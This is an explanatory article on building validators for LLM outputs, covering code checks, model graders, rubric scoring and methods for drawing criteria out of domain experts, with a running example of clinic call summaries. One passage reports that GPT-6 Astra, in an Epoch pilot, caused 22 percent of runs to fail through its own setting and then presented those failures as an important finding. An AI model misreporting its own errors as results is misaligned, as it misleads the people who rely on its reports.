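# Task-specific criteria for validating LLM outputs: eliciting them from domain experts and aligning model graders with them

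## What task-specific criteria and validators are

Large language models (LLMs) generate text in response to a prompt, a written instruction. Many organisations now run the same prompt thousands of times on different material, and somebody has to decide what a good output looks like and check the outputs against that decision. A criterion is a stated requirement that an output of one particular task must meet. A validator is any automatic check of an output against a criterion. People who build such systems need to find the right criteria and then find out whether their validators apply those criteria as a knowledgeable person would.

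Suppose a clinic uses a model to summarise telephone calls between doctors and patients. The prompt contains the transcript of a call and asks for a summary of about 150 words with six named fields, such as the complaint, the medicines and the follow-up. It also asks the model to leave out personal information about the patient, because people outside the clinic will read the summary. The clinic takes thousands of calls a month, and its staff do not have time to read every summary.

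Length is the easiest requirement to check. Once somebody has decided what "near 150" means, a few lines of code can count the words and apply the limits. If the limits are 130 and 170, a summary of 171 words fails, however good it is. A validator written as an ordinary program is called a code check. It takes very little compute and gives the same answer every time, and anyone who reads the program can see exactly what it tests.

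The six-field requirement means that every field must be filled in and that its contents must be correct. A code check can search for the six headings and confirm that some text follows each, but it can't verify that the text is correct. A summary that lists a drug under "medicines" would pass even if the doctor had mentioned that drug only to rule it out. To catch this error, a person or a second language model has to compare the summary with the transcript. A language model prompted or trained to judge outputs against criteria is called a grader; papers also use the terms "LLM-as-a-judge" and "autorater". The grader's prompt for this field might contain the transcript, the summary, the question "Did the doctor prescribe or change every medicine listed?" and an instruction to answer yes or no and give a reason.

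Code checks can detect only some personal information. They can find telephone numbers and email addresses by their pattern, and can search for the patient's name if the clinic supplies it. But a summary that describes the patient as the head teacher of the only school on a small island identifies one person without containing a name or a number. Code checks can also flag text that isn't personal information. For example, a search for the surname Parkinson will fail a harmless summary about Parkinson's disease. The clinic probably wants a code check for the patterns and a grader for the rest.

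### Where the criteria come from, and who judges

Everyone took for granted that the fields must be true to the call, and the clinic's prompt doesn't include this requirement. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) groups such unstated expectations with explicit instructions, like the word limit, as criteria based on the task itself. Other criteria are based on the model's past behaviour. For example, if the summaries keep confusing the patient with a relative who made the call, the clinic will want a criterion about that. Still others, such as the privacy requirement, are based on professional standards and law.

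Much of this requires knowledge that the system's developer lacks. A developer can write the word counter without help, but may not know whether leaving the date of the next blood test out of a follow-up field is a serious mistake or a reasonable way to keep it short. Judging that takes a domain expert, someone who works in the task's field, here a doctor or a nurse.

Experts contribute their judgment as labels. A label is a human's recorded judgment of one output, either overall or on one criterion. Overall labels are quicker to give but less informative. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build validators. EvalGen uses overall labels because labelling each criterion separately may take too much of the user's time. Users mark each output "good" or "bad". The tool takes "good" to mean that the output meets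 every criterion, but a "bad" label doesn't show which criterion the output failed. The paper therefore describes these labels as noisy but still informative.

### Rubrics and the arithmetic of a score

A rubric is a set of criteria and any weights, score levels and examples that go with them. Rubrics come from educational measurement, where teachers use them to mark essays. A holistic rubric yields one overall score, and an analytic rubric yields a separate score for each criterion. If a summary gets three points out of five on a holistic rubric, the clinic cannot tell whether the summary leaked a name or was only twenty words too long.

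*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, uses the analytic form by default. Its grader receives each criterion in a separate call, which lowers the risk that a good impression on one criterion influences the verdict on another. Separate verdicts also let a developer find the criteria on which a grader is unreliable and the parts of the system that need repair. A criterion can be binary (met or unmet), ordinal (ordered levels, such as one to five) or nominal (categories without an order). The grader may also answer that it cannot assess a criterion, for example if the clinic asks whether the medicines are correct but does not supply the transcript. Chen and colleagues call rubrics made up of minimal yes-or-no criteria "atomic", and regard the holistic form as a precursor of rubrics rather than a full rubric.

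Putting the verdicts back together into one number takes more decisions than one might expect. In Autorubric each criterion *i* has a value *v* (1 if met, 0 if unmet) and a weight *w*, which may be negative for faults. As long as at least one weight is positive, the score is

score = (*v*₁*w*₁ + *v*₂*w*₂ + …) ÷ (sum of the positive weights),

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. Say the clinic gives weight 2 to complete fields, 1 to length and 3 to "contains no personal information". A summary that is complete and of the right length but names the patient then scores (2 + 1 + 0) ÷ 6 = 0.5. Now let the clinic reword the privacy criterion as a fault, "contains personal information", with weight −3. The same summary scores (2 + 1 − 3) ÷ 3 = 0. Nothing about the summary or the verdicts has changed. And if the clinic may not release a name under any circumstances,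 neither number is of much use to it, because it needs a rule that one leak fails the summary whatever the other verdicts are.

The choice between a code check and a grader matters even for simple properties. Rao and Callison-Burch had a grader built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash assess 100 synthetic chatbot conversations on six criteria, one of which sorted the replies by length. The grader matched the reference label 81 percent of the time, but it found 70 percent of the replies labelled too brief and only 14 percent of those labelled too wordy. A word count could not simply have replaced the grader there, because whether a reply is too wordy is partly a matter of judgment. Where the requirement is a number, as at the clinic, a code check is the better choice because it avoids such errors.

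### Why a general score does not settle the matter

Existing benchmarks rank models by their results on standard tests, and general-purpose graders rate single outputs for qualities such as helpfulness, but neither includes the clinic's requirements. A fluent, accurate 400-word summary that opens with the patient's name could score high on helpfulness, but the clinic would be unable to use it. In the patient's own medical file, the name would be required. Whether a text is right depends on its use, so a score computed without considering that use can at best correlate with whether the text is right.

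A high general score can leave open whether a model does a particular job well enough, as a test from November 2026 illustrates. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a general index of model capability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the index with a score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Epoch also tried both models and four others on tasks drawn from its own work, and held the results to the standard it sets for employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six fell short of that standard.

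In an earlier round with older models, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored each output by the share of rubric items it met, using the criteria by which Epoch would judge an employee. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65 percent, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work had a human submitted it. This is partly because the items a model meets may be the easy ones. Both models made mistakes that someone who knows the job would easily notice. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

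These averages are rough. The October round had 11 tasks in five areas, with one attempt at each and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a few different verdicts could move the averages noticeably. The general index is also informative. October's two leaders, which tied on Epoch's own tasks, scored close together on the index, at 166 and 169. But Epoch had to apply its own standard to find out whether a model's work would be acceptable there. Doing so can also give an organisation grounds to hand work over. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

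### From word overlap to graders

For most of the 2000s and 2010s, researchers scored generated text by its overlap with a human-written reference. BLEU, which a team at IBM published in 2002 for machine translation, measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE, a family of measures published in 2004 for summaries, mostly does the reverse and measures the share of the reference's words or word sequences that occur in the output. Both require a reference for every input, and both barely penalize the clinic's worst case, a patient's name in an otherwise perfect summary, because the name changes the overlap by only a word or two.

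In 2023, with models such as GPT-4 available, researchers began to use language models as graders on a large scale. Chen and colleagues single out two works from that year: MT-Bench, where the grader gives one overall judgment, and G-Eval, where it scores separate dimensions of quality. Researchers still chose those dimensions. Tools for prompt developers then let users supply their own criteria. In promptfoo, for example, a user can write "The response is not apologetic" and have a model test every output against it. EvalLM, a research prototype from 2023, compared the outputs of two prompts on criteria that the user had defined. According to Shankar and colleagues, it was the only such tool that could calculate how well the grader agreed with the user's expectations, though its user study did not cover that feature. Their own EvalGen followed in April 2024 and was designed around agreement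 with the user. A model proposes criteria and writes several candidate validators for each while the user labels some outputs. The tool then keeps the candidates that best fit the labels and reports how well they fit.

### Who validates the validators

People use model graders because they cannot trust a language model's outputs unchecked, but a grader's verdicts are also a language model's outputs. The title of the EvalGen paper, "Who Validates the Validators?", refers to this problem, which no later tool has removed. Shankar and colleagues list some of the faults that graders inherit. Small changes in the wording or format of a prompt can alter the answers, and a model that has to pick the best of several responses may favour one because of its place in the list. They also recall the claim, made in a paper, that GPT-4 could ace MIT's examinations in electrical engineering and computer science.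 Critics found serious flaws in the work within hours, including the use of GPT-4 to grade its own answers.

Those examples involve older models, but newer graders still disagree with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch had two graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, assess reports from three automated research systems on a benchmark of 65 research questions, using 931 binary criteria written by experienced AI researchers. The graders gave the same verdict in 78.5 percent of cases. OpenAI's system met 62 percent of the weighted criteria according to one grader and 77 percent according to the other. Both graders ranked Google's system first, but its lead over OpenAI's was statistically significant only when Claude was the grader.

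Human labels are the obvious remedy, but collecting them is slow. If the clinic has 10,000 summaries and a nurse needs two minutes to read one alongside its transcript, labelling them all takes more than 330 hours, after which the clinic no longer needs a grader for those summaries. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that a user could fully align a grader with their own judgment only by labelling every output, which would defeat the purpose of having a grader. EvalGen therefore asks for labels on a sample, and the user has to trust the grader on the rest. Even the sample labels are less reliable than they look, because the practitioners who tried the tool kept revising their criteria as they graded, which the paper calls criteria drift.

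## How criteria are drawn out of domain experts

The clinic could ask an experienced nurse to write down what makes a good call summary. The nurse would probably answer that it should be accurate and complete, which a developer could have guessed, and leave out much of what they check when reading one. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell". Knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words is called tacit knowledge.

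*BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) connects Polanyi's remark with the "expert blind spot", a term from a 2003 paper by Nathan and Petrosino. With practice, judgments that once took several steps of reasoning turn into immediate recognition, and an expert asked to explain one can then report the conclusion but not the steps. In research on medical training, experts who described a surgical procedure without help mentioned 20 of its 46 steps on average, and 31 when an interviewer prompted them. Judging a summary is a different skill, and nobody has a full list of a nurse's standards to compare against, but there is little reason to expect the standards a nurse describes to be complete.

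It is also hard to state criteria for outputs one has not seen. In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people while they used EvaluLLM, an early IBM prototype in which a grader compared pairs of outputs using criteria that the user wrote in free text. The participants had to find the best model for writing news headlines. They had to enter criteria before seeing any headlines, and one participant struggled for that reason. Another found it hard "to figure out what it means for a title to be good". Participants wanted to start from templates and revise over several rounds, and they tended to deal with accuracy first and style later. The eight participants, whom the paper calls "domain experts", were data scientists and engineers who evaluate models for a living, so their difficulties are weak evidence of how an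 editor would have fared with headlines.

The usual remedy is to give experts something concrete to react to, or to work from judgments they have already made.

### Interviews and cognitive task analysis

The "expert systems" of the 1980s imitated specialists by applying if-then rules, which programmers had to get from people. Zou and Xu list the main methods for doing this. In a structured interview, prepared questions lead the expert through a decision step by step. In a think-aloud session, the expert does the task and says what they are thinking. In the critical decision method, the interviewer takes the expert back through a difficult real incident and reconstructs the judgments they made. Interviewers have less to translate when the criteria are for a grader, because these can stay in ordinary sentences, whereas expert systems needed a formal rule language.

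Medical researchers call these methods cognitive task analysis. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a way to elicit, document and pass on experts' tacit knowledge of how they make decisions. For example, for *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* (2015), Zupanc, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues filmed 20 experienced doctors who thought aloud while performing colonoscopies. The researchers then interviewed nine of the doctors with probing questions and sorted the transcripts into categories.

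A 2026 proposal from two surgical societies, *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, is closer to the clinic's problem because it produces a scoring instrument. Two to four experts first watch videos of an operation, divide it into phases and steps, and describe what the finished work should look like. In a workshop, they watch more videos and list the skills and likely errors at each step. The interviews come after the workshop, with questions structured around these lists. The workshop stage alone should take about a month.

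At the clinic, a nurse could think aloud while reading summaries next to their transcripts. The developer might notice that the nurse always compares the medicines with the patient's allergies first, a check that no one had written down. But the nurse can voice only what they are aware of, so they may not mention their most practised checks unless somebody asks about them.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) adapts cognitive task analysis to AI outputs. Its authors all list an affiliation with Forum AI, the company whose evaluation method the paper presents, and two also belong to universities. The company spent several hundred hours interviewing senior practitioners, including former intelligence directors and hospital leaders. The experts judged the same AI-written answers and explained their reasoning. Interviewers asked about cues (what in the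 answer led to the verdict), comparisons with other answers, and counterfactuals (what would have changed the verdict).

Experts from different professions worked in roughly the same order. They decided what kind of response the request called for, looked at how the response handled the request's assumptions, checked for field-specific signs of quality, and then judged the response as a whole. A small group inside the company turned the transcripts into draft standards, each with a rating scale and a space for reasons. The group used examples to revise the drafts until outside experts could apply them consistently.

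Forum AI's first application was news, and its standard for political neutrality shows what interviewing experts can add. The experts settled on a flowchart that starts by classifying the request. If a user asks for the case for one side, an answer that argues that side counts as neutral, and a refusal counts as a failure. A grader told only that "the answer must be balanced" could easily get both cases wrong.

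The paper does report a gain in grading the quality of the sources that answers cite. It compares its expert-guided grader with two that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex built from a short task description. The expert-guided grader's agreement with the experts on which sources were bad was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the other two. When scoring a whole answer's sourcing from 0 to 100, the expert-guided grader was off by 12.8 points on average, and the others by 28.9 and 27.6.

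The interviews may not explain this large difference. The developers had also tuned the expert-guided grader against expert labels, whereas the coding agents had no labels and one round of revision. The definition of a "bad" source also came from the experts' own categories, which the agents never saw. Isolating the effect of the interviews would require giving both sides the same labels. Goldfarb and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

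Zou and Xu did compare conversation with solitary writing, but they wanted explanations of reasoning to train models on, not criteria. One of them, an expert in narrative fiction, produced 20 explanations in dialogue with the other and 20 alone, and three language models rated all 40. The dialogues scored 4.80 for naturalness and the solo texts 1.30, which is to be expected because a transcript of someone thinking in conversation will read more like live thought. The solo texts contained more information for their length. The dialogues also scored higher for completeness of reasoning, which would matter most for criteria, but the difference was not statistically significant. The surgical result, where prompting recovered 11 of the 26 missing steps, is still the better evidence for interviewing.

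### Rubrics that experts write

Experts can also write the criteria themselves, without an interview. The best-known example is HealthBench, a medical benchmark OpenAI published in 2025. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation and 185 per physician. Each conversation has its own rubric, which lists what a good reply to that patient or clinician should contain and what faults it should avoid. The criteria are therefore very specific, but most of the work cannot be reused for other conversations.

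Chen and colleagues call such work prohibitively expensive and cite this as the reason for having models write rubrics, but they give no figure. Assuming a physician needs five minutes per criterion, the writing alone would take about 4,000 hours, not counting review. The clinic would need much less work because all its summaries come from the same prompt, so a single rubric of perhaps 15 criteria could serve for every call.

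Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) reduced the writing experts had to do by having a model draft each rubric. Their benchmark, *XpertBench*, comes from ByteDance and contains 1,346 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and education. Experts needed at least three years of practical experience and had to pass an examination and a trial assignment. Each could submit up to three tasks from their own work, each with a reference answer. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric from the task and the answer, and an expert turned the draft into checkpoints that a reader can mark true or false. Each checkpoint had to test a single requirement and name the concrete content that the response should contain.

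The experts weighted every checkpoint twice, first as essential, important or optional and then with a number from 1 to 10. At least one more expert in the field reviewed each rubric line by line and returned it until all problems were resolved, and senior experts spot-checked about 30 percent of the tasks. The finished rubrics average 17 checkpoints each, or roughly 23,000 in all. The developers also wanted experts to mark a sample response to each task, with reasons, as an example for the grader, but this took so much labour that they did it for only 245 tasks.

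A model-written draft of the criteria saves typing and gives the expert something to correct. It also directs the expert's attention to what the model included. The expert still has to remember whatever is missing, which is hard when the knowledge is tacit. XpertBench avoided part of this difficulty by keeping only tasks with clearly definable success criteria. The clinic, however, can't drop the follow-up field just because nobody has managed to define what a good one is.

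### From critiques to criteria

Experts who cannot list their standards can usually say what is wrong with a specific output. In error analysis, the expert reads an output with its input and writes open-ended comments on anything that bothers them. Someone then sorts the comments by type of failure, counts each type, and writes a criterion for each one worth checking. The sorting resembles what qualitative researchers call open coding, in which the categories come from the material rather than a predefined list.

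Suppose a nurse comments on 100 of the clinic's summaries, and 14 comments concern the follow-up field. One comment, on a field that reads "Call back if symptoms worsen," is "too vague, can't use this." The developer asks what the nurse needed, because a grader told only to fail vague follow-up fields would apply the model's own notion of vagueness. The nurse points to the transcript, where the doctor told the patient to call if the fever lasted beyond Thursday or breathing became difficult.

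The developer next asks whether the field would have been acceptable if the doctor had said only "call if it gets worse." The nurse says yes, so the problem is that the summary lost information, and a vague sentence is fine when the doctor was vague. The developer then asks whether it would be enough to mention the fever but not the Thursday deadline. The nurse says no, because whoever takes the next call needs the deadline. The developer now writes: "If the doctor told the patient when to seek help again, the follow-up field gives every symptom and time limit that the doctor named." A grader with the transcript can answer yes or no, or mark the criterion as not applicable when the doctor gave no such advice.

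The developer then tries the criterion on the other 13 summaries. Eight fail, as the nurse would expect. Five pass even though the nurse had complained about them. Their follow-up fields contain appointments that nobody made during the call, so they need their own criterion, such as "Every appointment in the follow-up field was agreed on the call." If the developer had only sorted the comments by field, "follow-up is wrong" would have covered two failures with opposite causes. It is safer to have the expert check the groups.

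Critiques only reveal faults that occur in the sample. If one summary in 500 leaks a name, a sample of 100 has an 82 percent chance of containing no leaks. In that case, the nurse will have no reason to mention privacy. For rare and serious faults, the clinic has to rely on interviews and the rules of the profession. Chen and colleagues describe two systems from 2026 that automatically collect error patterns from a model's past failures, but these also miss faults that don't appear in those failures.

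### Inferring criteria from past work

Many experts have already written thousands of comments on other people's drafts. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, tried to recover the criteria behind such comments. The researchers, at the company Sakana AI and the Institute of Science Tokyo, started from texts in which a reviewer had marked passages and commented on each. They used 60 percent of the texts for learning, 20 percent for choosing among rubrics and 20 percent for the final test. The procedure runs as follows:

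1. A language model reads the comments in the learning set and writes a first rubric, *R*₀. Each criterion states when to comment, which concern to raise and in how much detail, and where a neighbouring criterion takes over. It also includes example passages with their comments.
2. A model receives a text, one marked passage and the current rubric, *R*ₜ. It predicts the reviewer's comment and lists the criteria it used.
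3. A model compares the prediction with the real comment. It gives a score from 0 to 10 for whether both raise the same concern at the same level of detail, and adds a reason.
4. A model receives these results, with each score still attached to its passage, comments and criteria, and writes the next rubric, *R*ₜ₊₁. It can add a criterion for a concern that the predictions missed, split one that is too broad, clarify its limits, or merge duplicates.

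Steps 2 to 4 run ten times, and the rubric with the best score on the second set of texts goes to the final test. In the main experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro performed every step, including the scoring. Across nine tasks, predictions averaged 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the refined one. Predictions made with the three most similar past comments instead of a rubric averaged 3.97.

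The average combines tasks with very different gains. Only two tasks used comments that people had written during real reviews, and their average gain was about 0.6 points. The score rose from 3.00 to 3.42 on research proposals, which is within the variation between runs, and from 7.98 to 8.71 on essays. For the other seven tasks, the researchers had a model write the comments from an existing rubric, and the average gain was about 2.4 points. A method for recovering rubrics should do well on comments that came from a rubric, but a human reviewer's comments also depend on mood, time and other problems in the text.

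The original rubric is known for six of the constructed tasks, so the learned rubrics can be checked against it, which is rarely possible with real comments. A model rated how much of the original rubric the learned ones covered, and refinement raised the average from 8.07 to 9.24 out of 10. The rating for avoiding superfluous criteria fell from 7.99 to 7.80. The learned rubrics also helped a model revise poor drafts. After three rounds, the drafts met 4.30 more of the original criteria when the model used the refined rubric, and 3.41 more when it revised without a rubric.

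In the research proposals, written by students planning a bachelor's thesis, the reviewer vaguely remarked that one research question "also seems very general to me". The refined rubric contains a criterion for research questions that are too broad or imprecise, or that lack a measurable scope. This criterion generalises the comment fairly and identifies which parts of the proposal a grader should examine. But it doesn't specify how broad is too broad, so somebody would still have to ask the reviewer, as the developer asked the nurse.

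The experiments also supplied the marked passages, so they do not show whether a grader using the rubric could find the passages the reviewer would object to, as the clinic would need it to. A passage without a comment is also hard to interpret, since the reviewer may have approved of it or run out of time.

Criteria can also be learned from experts' finished work, even when the experts leave no comments. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta's research group FAIR and several universities, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) learned rubrics from the difference between expert writing and a model's attempt at the same task. They removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published paper and had a model write a replacement. They assumed that the human original was better, but ordinary graders comparing the two versions directly preferred the model's in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of cases,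 depending on the models involved. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped to produce, the model's version won every time.

Li and colleagues then optimised the instruction a model follows to write a rubric for a given paper. In each round, a second model received the current instruction, the average difference between the human and model scores, and the cases where the human section had lost. It then proposed a new instruction meant to widen the difference in the human's favour "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". A length limit kept the instruction from becoming a long list. The small first trial used eight papers for learning and five for validation. Over seven rounds, the average score of the human sections in the validation papers rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the average for the model's sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

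The first rubrics were checklists of the paper's claims and results, and a section scored higher the more of them it mentioned. This rewarded models for summarising the whole paper and penalised human authors for details they had left out on purpose. Later rubrics rewarded sections for being selective, concise and focused on their purpose. Few experienced authors would think to list these standards, though many would recognise them.

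There is some evidence that readers share them. The researchers used the learned rubrics to train a model, then compared its sections with the untrained version's, using their own papers and without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred the trained model's section 16 times out of 18, but the test was small and they were the only judges. The result also depends on the grader. Qwen3.5-27B, a weaker grader, still scored the model's stories and Wikipedia articles above the human-written ones under the learned rubrics.

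The clinic could apply the same idea to summaries that nurses wrote before it had the system. But the comparison would pick up any difference between the two sets. If the nurses used abbreviations and the model does not, abbreviations may become a criterion. If no summary in either set leaked a name, the comparison gives no reason to include privacy.

### Experts in a development team

Records of expert work are available only if the people involved agree to share them. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues followed a university team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, and one of the researchers worked on the team. Three developers were building a chatbot to give lecturers advice on teaching. The experts were consultants at the university's teaching centre and others with experience of teaching or of research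 on teaching. The developers had hoped to record real consultations, but dropped the plan because recording could have changed the conversations and put lecturers off, and because lecturers sometimes confide in the consultants about problems that could harm their careers. Instead, 18 experts typed advice to a simulated lecturer, which produced more than 130 dialogues.

The developers first drafted criteria from "best practices" they found online. They considered the draft too generic, so they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts heard how a grader would use the criteria, then edited the draft in a shared document. Next they saw chatbot answers with the grader's scores, and finally they tried the chatbot themselves.

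In the first review, the experts made the criteria more descriptive. After seeing where the grader's scores differed from their own judgments, they clarified wording, adjusted the numerical scales and added context. None of these edits changed the rubric's structure. Szymanski and colleagues attribute this to the experts being unable to rerun the grader to see what an edit did. One expert asked to be able to change a few words and watch the score. The explanation is plausible but untested, because no workshop offered live scoring. The experts may also have been fairly content with the draft, or short of time.

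Several of the experts had trouble keeping track of the task. They were supposed to evaluate the criteria the grader used to evaluate the chatbot, but they kept saying what they would want from the chatbot. One asked to see the criteria in advance, to have time to connect them with their own work. The confusion suggests that error analysis may suit experts better than editing a rubric, because experts give their opinion of the output and someone else turns it into criteria.

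The team also asked experts to grade whole conversations against the finished criteria, which meant reading each conversation, deciding which criteria applied, and giving a rating with a justification. This was so tedious that the developers took over, reasoning that they had learned from the workshops how the experts would judge. They discussed dropping criteria on which nearly every answer scored perfectly, because these did not help to tell two models apart. That makes sense for choosing a model, but the clinic should keep its privacy criterion even if every summary passes it for months.

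The experts took part because they were curious about AI, wanted the pay, and trusted the university. Some wanted to understand the tool before recommending it to lecturers, and one valued being included as a sceptic. They said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial project, so a company may find recruitment harder than this team did. Typing to the simulated lecturer tired them, and one managed only two or three conversations in a sitting before the prompts began to repeat.

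The experts also worried about what would happen to their knowledge. One consultant said they were giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" while it was trying to take their job. Most were confident that a chatbot could not replace them, particularly where lecturers needed confidentiality. But the team then generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on the experts' contributions and trained the chatbot on them, after which it was hard to trace any piece of advice to the person who had given it. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that consent forms state whether contributions will be used for training, evaluation or deployment, and that agreements settle who owns them. They also suggest that experts regularly review the system as it changes and receive recognition beyond an hourly wage, such as authorship or a share in the rights to what the system later produces.

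## How criteria from experts, lay users and models differ

Experts are expensive, and some have good reasons not to share what they know, so a developer may want to ask the system's users for criteria instead, or have a model write them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria that experts, lay users and models wrote when given the same task.

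The comparison covered nutrition and mathematics teaching, with five experts and five lay users in each field. The nutrition experts were registered dietitians with an average of 12 years' experience, and the mathematics experts were licensed mathematics teachers with an average of eight. The lay users had previously seen a dietitian, for nutrition, or had help from a tutor, for mathematics. The five models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

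Each participant worked on three prompts from their field. In the nutrition prompts, one person asked whether a cinnamon breakfast cereal was a good choice for someone managing their blood sugar, a woman with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, asked which foods to eat and avoid, and a 230-pound man asked about weight-loss diets. In the mathematics prompts, one student wanted hints on an equation with fractions, another wanted feedback on an incorrect solution, and a third wanted help with the quadratic formula.

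The people took part in 90-minute video interviews. For each prompt, they spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers, written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria and adding others. The models went through the same two steps. Three researchers sorted all the criteria by theme and counted them.

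### What each group wrote

The table paraphrases some of the criteria. "Daily value" is the reference amount for one day on US food labels.

| Prompt | Expert | Lay user | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cereal | Recommends cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar, and at least 10% for fibre and for protein | Lists every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Includes a detailed assessment of the added sugars and their potential impact |
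| Crohn's disease | Gives a fluid goal in ounces equal to half the body weight in pounds | Explains what Crohn's disease is and what it does | Offers clear, actionable advice tailored to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease |
| Weight loss | Leaves out specific diets such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting | Gives examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar | Advises against harmful or unsustainable diets |
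| Wrong solution | Tells the student that they divided where they should have subtracted | Points out anything wrong and asks questions to re-teach it | Uses appropriate notation and step-by-step calculations |

The dietitian's cereal criterion sets three limits that aren't in the prompt. A grader with the nutrition label could apply them without knowing anything about nutrition. The model's criterion leaves the grader to decide what counts as a detailed assessment, so a long paragraph that gets the sugar wrong might pass. The model's criterion for Crohn's disease mostly repeats the woman's description of herself.

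Experts also thought about what they would need to know before answering. Before seeing any answers, each dietitian wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about follow-up questions, while lay users and models wrote none. The dietitians wanted the system to ask about things like past diets and preferences, because correct advice is of little use to someone who won't follow it.

An exact criterion can still be inadequate. In the problem with the wrong solution, two cars start 120 miles apart and drive towards each other at 40 and 60 miles per hour. The student wrote 40*t* = 60*t* and concluded that *t* = 40/60. The teacher's criterion in the table corrects the algebra, but the equation is wrong because the two distances should add up to 120 miles, which gives *t* = 1.2 hours. A grader with only this criterion would pass a reply that left the wrong equation uncorrected. The teacher may have covered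 the equation in another criterion, but the example shows why expert criteria also need a second reader.

Lay users wrote about what they would want as readers, such as plain language, affordable food, headings and bullet points. In nutrition, they wrote an average of 1.8 criteria each about visual formatting before seeing any answers, compared with 0.4 for each model and none for the dietitians.

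In both nutrition and mathematics, the models wrote more criteria than the experts or lay users did. The study's averages for the three nutrition prompts add up to about 27 criteria per model, 22 per dietitian and 19 per lay user, all written from the prompts alone. In mathematics, the totals were about 26 per model, 14 per teacher and 13 per lay user.

### What changed after they read the answers

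People mostly reacted to what was wrong or missing in the answers. When an answer called a cereal's sugar content "likely high", a dietitian added a criterion that it should say "high" if the added sugar exceeds 20 percent of the daily value. When another answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a criterion ruling out both, but the models did not flag them. Lay users asked for missing information, such as a calorie threshold.

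The models tended to write criteria that described what the answers already contained. One answer to the fractions problem multiplied both sides by 4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a criterion requiring the response to identify that step. Such criteria are a problem because the answers they come from will always pass. Models also wrote fewer criteria about diet safety after reading the answers (an average of 0.2, down from 1.2), while dietitians wrote more (2.0, up from 1.2).

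Some of the new criteria contradicted each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated a criterion that the cereal answer should explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar, but a dietitian wanted the term left out. For the fractions problem, a teacher wanted the response to stop after the first hint because the student did not need the other steps yet, while GPT-4o generated a criterion that the response should break down the next steps. That criterion would reward a more complete answer, which is usually better but here defeats the purpose of a hint.

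Experts also contradicted each other. One teacher did not want the answer on quadratic equations to describe what the discriminant does (it shows how many solutions an equation has), but another wanted its implications included. So a model's criterion isn't necessarily wrong because one expert disagrees with it.

All three groups also converged on features they had seen in the answers. One cereal answer opened with its verdict, and a dietitian then required the verdict to come first. Before seeing the answers, no expert in either field had written a criterion about visual formatting. Afterwards, dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 and teachers 1.8, close to the lay users' 1.6. Dietitians also went from no criteria about whether answers were easy to understand to an average of 4.2, more than the lay users' 1.8. The lay users' greater concern with clarity and layout is therefore mostly a difference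 in what people think of before seeing an answer.

The themes that declined are harder to interpret. Dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about follow-up questions when working from the prompts and 0.6 after reading the answers. The answers may have narrowed their attention, as Szymanski and colleagues suggest. But the second count includes only new and revised criteria, so dietitians who were satisfied with their original criteria had no reason to write them again.

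### Who should write criteria, and when

Szymanski and colleagues propose a workflow in stages:

1. Experts write criteria from the prompt, before they see any outputs.
2. A model writes basic checks that an output does everything the prompt asks, also without seeing outputs. It can help people turn vague wishes into statements that a grader can apply.
3. Lay users contribute criteria while they test the product, which adds little cost because developers usually run such tests anyway.
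4. If the budget allows, experts return to read outputs slowly, marking errors and omissions instead of giving quick overall scores.

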